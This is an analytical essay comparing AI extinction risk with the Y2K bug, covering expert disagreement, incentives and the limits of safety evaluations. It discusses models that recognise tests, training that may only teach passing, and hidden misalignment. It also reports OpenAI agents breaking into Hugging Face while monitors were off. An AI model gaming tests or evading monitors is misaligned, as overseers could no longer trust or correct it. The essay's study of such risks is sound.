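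Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in testing AI systems. Better tests could show how dangerous the systems are and which safeguards work, before governments commit much larger sums. If the results are reassuring, the tests could also save money, as tests of lifts did before 2000.

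## How AI risk resembles the millennium bug and how it differs

Pinker takes Y2K as evidence that technologists can frighten themselves over very little. Others have drawn different lessons for AI, and some see the response to Y2K as an example to follow.

### Other lessons from Y2K

Some people who worry about AI regard Y2K as a model of success. Engineers found a dangerous fault in the world's computers, governments and companies shared what they learned, and the most important repairs were ready in time. Y2K is usually contrasted with Covid-19. Companies had about three years to fit Y2K repairs into their budgets, and the work on each system ended once it was repaired. In March 2020, governments had about three weeks to decide on lockdowns and didn't know how long they would have to keep them. Engineers could also change the date on a computer to see what would happen if nobody did anything,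 while governments couldn't see in advance what hospitals would be like in April.

The Y2K repairs may well have gone smoothly because people could test for the fault and had to repair each system only once. If so, their success is encouraging only about dangers that work the same way.

In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* (late 2023), the columnist Peggy Noonan describes an acquaintance's theory that this century has been "a reverse Y2K", in which computers did little harm on the night itself but a great deal in later years, when hardly anybody was watching them. Noonan thinks that people accepted social media without alarm partly because 2000 had turned out all right, and that they are now accepting AI just as passively. She wants them to pay attention "as if this is Y2K, only real".

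Noonan offers no evidence that Y2K made people complacent, and people have welcomed many inventions without a false alarm first. Her charge of passivity is also out of date. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed part of their training to improve safety, and that some researchers and leaders in the industry want AI development to slow down soon.

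Loeb uses Y2K to show that people can depend on technology they don't use. By the 1990s, people who never touched a computer still relied on unseen computers for their electricity and wages, and on choices that programmers had made decades earlier to save money. Companies are now building AI into banking, telecommunications, and the oil and gas industries, again for efficiency, so people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it too. Loeb thinks extinction scenarios distract from this dependence, and says that nobody can tell from Y2K whether AI will end the world.

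Loeb is right about what we cannot learn from Y2K, but the two worries are less separate than the essay suggests. Noonan wonders, as many people do, why we could not unplug a dangerous AI. An AI that drafts emails would be much easier to unplug than one that runs the payment system.

Others who worry about AI think the comparison is poor, because Y2K was a specific problem that engineers knew how to solve. By the end of 1999, governments were fairly confident because they had carried out their plan. No plan for controlling AI far more capable than people has that kind of support among experts. This objection is correct, but it is only a reason to think AI would be harder to fix if it were dangerous, so someone who doubts the danger, as Pinker does, can accept all of it.

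Thomas calls Y2K a near miss and thinks people draw the wrong lesson when they use it to dismiss expert warnings. His 2017 lecture is not about AI, but some of its lessons apply to AI. One is that engineers should avoid designs in which a single fault can make many unrelated systems fail together. Another is that people can act with great urgency once they see the need, especially if auditors and regulators force company boards to pay attention.

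Thomas's advice about experts does not depend on his belief that the repairs averted a disaster. Even if Y2K was a false alarm, one mistake by one group of experts is a poor reason to ignore another group on a different subject.

### Seven features compared

How far any of these lessons applies to AI depends on how alike the two dangers are.

| Feature | Y2K bug | Existential risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
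| Date | 1 January 2000, with some failures earlier | None |
| Mechanism | Clear for single programs, unclear for society as a whole | In dispute at almost every step |
| Test in advance | Set the clock forward | Partial tests of existing models |
| Repair | Several known methods | No agreed method for AI far more capable than people |
| Expert opinion | Agreement on the fault, and by late 1999 mostly on the outcome | Deep division |
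| Who pays | Mostly the owner of the faulty system | Developers pay for caution, while everyone bears the risk |
| Reaction to the repair | None | A model may learn to pass the tests |

Many of the warnings about both Y2K and AI came from people who built the technology, some of whom stood to gain from the warnings. In both cases, the worst forecasts depended on problems spreading from one place to many others, and a single flaw could affect many systems at once. But most of the features that made Y2K manageable are missing or only partly present in the case of AI.

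### A danger without a date

Nobody could postpone the year 2000, so managers who would otherwise have put off the Y2K work for ever had to finish it. Thomas says most companies aimed for December 1998, to leave a year for mistakes. Once the date had passed, people could also see that some forecasts were wrong, such as Yardeni's forecast of a worldwide recession.

Warnings about AI have no fixed date, unlike those about the millennium bug. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. Nobody can say that this forecast has failed until 2043. The lack of a date makes the danger harder to deal with, because companies can keep putting off safety work. It also makes the warning harder to test, since a forecaster can repeatedly choose a later date for the disaster. Sceptics can reasonably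 ask for forecasts that could fail sooner, such as what the next generation of models will be able to do.

The lack of a fixed date does have one advantage, though, because people can choose when to build a more capable AI, whereas they could not delay the year 2000. A developer who finds a serious problem can hold the model back. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute MIRI, favors going much further than that. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, but believes that sufficiently aggressive government policy could prevent this.

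One remedy for AI risk is not to build the technology, an option that did not exist for Y2K. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, though, the world would lose whatever such an AI could have done for it, a far greater loss than the money spent on Y2K repairs. Rivals would also have to agree not to build it. Noonan quotes Hinton as saying that we will not stop, because countries are competing with each other. She finds this more of an excuse than an argument, and asks whether America would copy China in anything, however terrible. But the difficulty is real, since a country that stopped alone would still be exposed to an AI built elsewhere.

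### How AI would do the damage

In 1999 a programmer could show with a short calculation how a computer would get someone's age wrong. The argument for AI existential risk has more steps, and each can be disputed. Bensinger and colleagues claim that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability, that a superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such an AI would be lethal.

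Other people who fear AI would make the argument differently. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published by their company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to".

Marcus thinks superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day, but he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over or soon will be. He most doubts the last step, that a superintelligent machine with a motive would have a way to kill every human being. He says he has never seen the people who predict this explain it with any sophistication. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction weak and unconvincing.

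People who worry about AI risk can reply that the details are inherently unpredictable. Bensinger and colleagues recall that, within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. A professional could have predicted defeat from the gap in skill without knowing which moves would win.

This reply is partly right. A large enough gap in ability makes it plausible that humans would lose a conflict with an AI. But Go players start with equal resources, while an AI would begin with no territory and would rely on people to run its power stations. Showing that there would be a conflict at all, or that no humans would survive it, requires further argument.

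A vaguer threat is harder to fix and harder to establish, because nobody can point to the faulty part. Believers in AI risk tend to stress that it is hard to fix and sceptics that it is hard to establish, and both are right.

People who take the danger seriously also disagree about where it comes from. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (RohanS, 2026) asked whether most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals or from those that do so very rarely. He was about 90% confident that today's systems nearly always try to do what their developers and users intend, but he thought the rare exceptions could still carry a risk of more than 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that AIs with consistently bad goals probably account for most of the danger, although rare lapses would make it worse.

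Tests of ordinary behaviour are much better at finding an AI that always behaves dangerously than one that rarely does. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one request in a million. If testers try 100,000 requests, they have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then sends the model a billion requests a day, it will behave dangerously about 1,000 times a day, though most of these lapses might do no harm.

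### What the experts believe

Y2K experts disagreed about how much damage the bug would do, but they agreed that it existed, and testing brought their forecasts closer together. After engineers tested embedded chips, for example, they cut their projected failure rate to almost zero.

A statement by the Center for AI Safety says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger and colleagues point out that its signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. This makes it hard to call the fear a fringe belief. But a person could sensibly sign while thinking extinction very unlikely, because signing doesn't commit anyone to a probability.

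Experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. Hinton has said that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that he thought the existential threat was more than 50%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance at 3% by 2100.

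Tournament participants are not a random sample of the field, and people who speak to reporters about extinction are even less representative. Still, these figures don't fit Pinker's remark that most AI researchers dismiss the threat, unless giving disaster a probability of a few percent counts as dismissing it.

The tournament participants' failure to reach agreement is a more important difference from Y2K than the size of any one estimate. They could not test their claims about AI the way engineers tested chips for the Y2K bug. Their disagreement is not evidence that AI is safe, but it means that a government cannot simply ask the experts and do as they say.

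### Repairs and who pays for them

By January 1997, the British standards body BSI had published four rules for software that handled dates. One was that no value of the current date should interrupt a system's operation, and another was that systems must treat 2000 as a leap year. Companies wrote the rules into contracts, so suppliers knew what they had promised and customers could check that they had done it.

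Nothing comparable exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra says that AI companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove. People outside each company also know too little about how large the risk currently is, what the company is doing about it and how well that works. She thinks a serious discussion of safety standards cannot begin without this knowledge.

There is no agreed fix for AI risk either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the name evhub, Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned", meaning that they largely behave as people want, but he remains very worried about later ones. In a September 2026 post that Marcus reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

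Marcus disagrees with him about extinction but agrees on this point, writing that none of the safety research funded by people who fear extinction has led to a working solution to the central problem. If the danger is real, it is therefore worse than Y2K, because money alone will not remove it. A sceptic can reply that nobody could design a repair for a fault that nobody has specified. Both sides can cite the lack of a repair, so it does little to settle whether the danger exists.

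The incentives are also different. A bank that ignored the Y2K bug risked losing its own customers and gained no advantage over competitors that repaired their systems. An AI developer that slows down for safety pays for the delay and may lose business to rivals that don't. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who never used the product. Cotra similarly argues that scientists outside the companies would probably balance speed against safety differently, because a loss of control would harm them but they have much less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do.

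These incentives make Y2K a weaker reason to expect that companies will deal with extinction risk unprompted, though companies have better reasons to fix the everyday failures that annoy their own customers. The incentives are not evidence that the risk is real, since a factory would also rather not pay for filters when its smoke is harmless.

A good method for making AI safe could spread from one company to the rest, as Y2K patches did, but Cotra says companies' public reports usually give too little detail for a competitor to copy what they describe. Sharing the details privately is legally and socially difficult, so she thinks companies learn from each other mainly through publication.

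### What could play the part of the clock

Setting a clock forward was a good test for the millennium bug because engineers knew what would trigger the fault and could change only the date. The program they tested was usually the one that would be running on 1 January 2000, and it would respond to a simulated midnight just as it would to the real one. If it failed, they could normally set the clock back and carry on.

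Nobody can do this with AI. We don't know which situations would make a model act against people. The models that cause most concern do not exist yet, so evaluators have to study weaker ones and extrapolate. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. A full rehearsal of an AI seizing control would be dangerous if the AI succeeded. Evaluators therefore test parts of the danger separately, mainly what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

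A test of ability is most reassuring when the model fails it. In June 2026, the independent evaluation group METR (2026) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 completed some that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, and METR found that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. It had to rely on other evidence, including the model's mistakes on an open-ended research task and a little information from Anthropic. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. (Evaluators watch for this ability because an AI that could do AI research might help to build much more capable successors very quickly.)

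Anthropic had already run into the same difficulty with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. But the model had done so well on most tests of its ability to work independently that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. The survey is some evidence, but it is closer to asking managers whether their software is ready for 2000 than to testing the software with the clock set forward.

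In November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, such as those where a computer can check the answer. It thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Evaluators can also study unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Studying the strongest internal models gives some warning of what may come next, but evaluators still can't test future models.

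Tests of behaviour have a different weakness. Searching for two-digit years did not change them, but developers can train a model until it passes a safety test. That training may have made the model safer or only taught it to pass, and Cotra says it is hard to tell which. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

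A clean test result is therefore less reassuring than a controller that worked after Kraft had changed the date, but it still has some value. If people treat every failed test as a sign of danger and every passed test as a sign of concealment, no test can reassure them, and Barnett and colleagues would be right to call such a fear unfalsifiable. The less likely a dangerous model is to pass a test, the more a pass should reassure people.

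In the 1990s a customer could test a computer without asking its manufacturer, but outsiders who want to test the strongest AI models need the developer's cooperation and may not be free to publish what they find. METR saw a great deal of private information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

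This is a reasonable motive, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but readers then can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that readers can disagree with them and learn which evaluators are good.

### Why the calm so far doesn't test the safeguards

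Anthropic claimed in its August report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

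The reason for the low risk matters as much as the low risk itself. If a payroll program ran perfectly throughout 1996, that was no sign that anyone had repaired it, because it did not yet have to deal with the year 2000. Similarly, a model that is not capable of causing a catastrophe will not cause one, whether its safeguards are excellent or useless. The absence of a catastrophe is then weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as a quiet night in a country that had finished its repairs was weak evidence about whether the repairs had been needed.

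The absence of an AI catastrophe does not prove that developers have learned to control their models, or that their safeguards are bad. It is evidence against predictions that the models of 2026 would be catastrophic. A sceptic can fairly say that, according to the best outside assessment, the danger from Anthropic's models was low in July of that year.

But an assurance based on limited ability has to be renewed with every new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) had similarly agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of the models' limited abilities. A year later that reason still held but showed signs of weakening. Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks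 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

As models become more capable, safety will depend more on their safeguards. Anthropic is only moderately confident in its own. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally, but if they did, it says its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

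In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People worried about AI risk can read this partial failure as the sort of thing they predicted, while sceptics can read it as an ordinary security lapse, since *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that monitors that would have raised the alarm were not running.

Developers can test such monitors without waiting for a dangerous model. They can deliberately plant a fault in a model, or instruct it to attempt something forbidden in a closed environment, and see whether the monitors detect it. This is the closest equivalent for safeguards to the Y2K test of setting a computer's clock forward. It is a weaker test because it covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant, whereas Kraft's engineers knew exactly which date to enter.
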